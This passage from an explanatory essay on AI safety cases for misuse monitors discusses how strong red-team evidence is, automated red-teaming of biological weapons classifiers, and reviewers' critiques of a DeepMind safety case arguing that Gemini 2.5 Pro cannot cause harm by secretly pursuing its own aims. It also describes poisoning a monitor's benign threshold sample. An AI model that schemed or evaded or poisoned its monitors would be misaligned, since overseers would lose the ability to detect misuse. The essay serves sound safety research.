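Skilled red-teamers can provide much stronger evidence with far fewer tests. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. A single failed campaign then lowers the probability of a weak system from 50% to 10%. But if the campaign would also break 85% of strong systems, its failure lowers that probability only to 40%. A red team's high success rate on other models is therefore not enough to show that its failure is strong evidence. A developer could check by giving the same testers an older monitor with a known hole, without telling them, and seeing whether they find it.

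Future attackers may also be better than today's testers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean that risks are low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that the company may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than those it can simulate using methods such as bounties. Anthropic therefore built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties it had run on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. It reports that, on eight questions per generation, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

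A safety case based only on those bounties could therefore have greatly overestimated the time a well-equipped attacker would need. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's system, but they may build similar systems.

The best reply is to give each claim an expiry date. Suppose the fastest known attack takes 400 hours, and better tools halve that time every six months. A claim that attacks take at least 100 hours would remain true for a year. The developer could set the claim to expire after six months and repeat the tests with the newest methods. Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend testing throughout deployment, letting red-teamers search the internet and even buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a misuser might.

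An expiry date works only if attackers improve at a predictable rate, and they can improve suddenly, so the claim also needs conditions that end it early. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers justify how long a safety case stays valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Even then, withdrawing a claim does not undo past harm or recover leaked weights.

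### What reviewers have criticised

Barrett's team spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument but found its top claim too vague to review. The claim did not define "severe harm" or specify whether the "AI model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. A safety case about misuse could have the same problem if its top claim covers "the model" but the developer tested only the chat service.

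The reviewers also questioned a central premise, that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. They pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If a safety case is wrong about how harm happens, good test results don't make it valid. A safety case for a misuse monitor could be wrong in a similar way if it assumes that a novice needs weeks of help. Barrett and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers should try to show that a system is unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe.

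Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases concentrate on tests at release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the evidence. By that standard, a misuse safety case should also explain why the model needs dangerous knowledge, how the developer chose the probe's training data, and who can change the threshold. Otherwise, it may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

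In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Greenblatt doubts that safety cases should be the main focus. He predicts that this focus will mostly lead developers to write bad safety cases and make their staff less likely to look for evidence of risk. He prefers reports that set out the risks, but still wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly that a model is safe. Risk reports can also be unconvincing. The research organisation METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on the risks of AI automating research and development, did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

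*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which Barrett also led, finds that developers do not share their models' safety cases with businesses that build on those models, so the businesses cannot use them in their own safety cases. It also warns that someone could attack the systems that produce the safety evidence. For example, an attacker could slip harmful prompts into the benign sample that sets a monitor's threshold, which Shire and Kim showed could destroy the monitor's recall.

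### What should the claim name?

A claim that people can check has to specify what it covers and what would end it. An invented example might read:

*At most 5% of people who can only send text to this service, and who spend up to 100 hours each, would get undetected help with the listed steps in making a biological weapon. The monitor flags no more than 0.1% of benign exchanges.*

| What to name | Example | What withdraws the claim |
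|---|---|---|
| Access | Text through the public service, with no fine-tuning and no weights | The weights leak, or the provider discovers a route that bypasses the monitor |
| Effort | 100 hours per person, using publicly available tools | A new method makes attacks much faster |
| Domain | A published list of steps in making biological weapons | Experts identify an important step that the list leaves out |
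| Model version | One named release, with a fixed set of tools | The provider changes the model or its tools without repeating the tests |
| Threshold | One named score, on a named version of the monitor | The provider changes either one, or false positives exceed 0.1% |
| Expiry | Six months after testing | The date passes without a new test |

To support the 5% figure with 95% confidence, a developer would need 59 representative testers to each spend 100 hours and fail. That total of 5,900 hours is more than three times the hours spent in Anthropic's test of its probe-based system. A developer with a smaller budget can claim a higher percentage or fewer hours per person. The claim also needs a clearly defined domain. For example, Anthropic has published a list of which cyber harms Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

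Before making the claim, the provider should decide what it will do if it has to withdraw the claim, such as tightening the threshold, limiting access to vetted customers or taking the model offline. How quickly it acts can matter more than the monitor's usual performance. In the invented calculation, suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that makes both middle factors 1 until the provider responds, and that harm follows quickly. The expected number of events that year rises from 1 to about 9 if the provider takes a month to respond, but only to about 1.3 if it takes a day.
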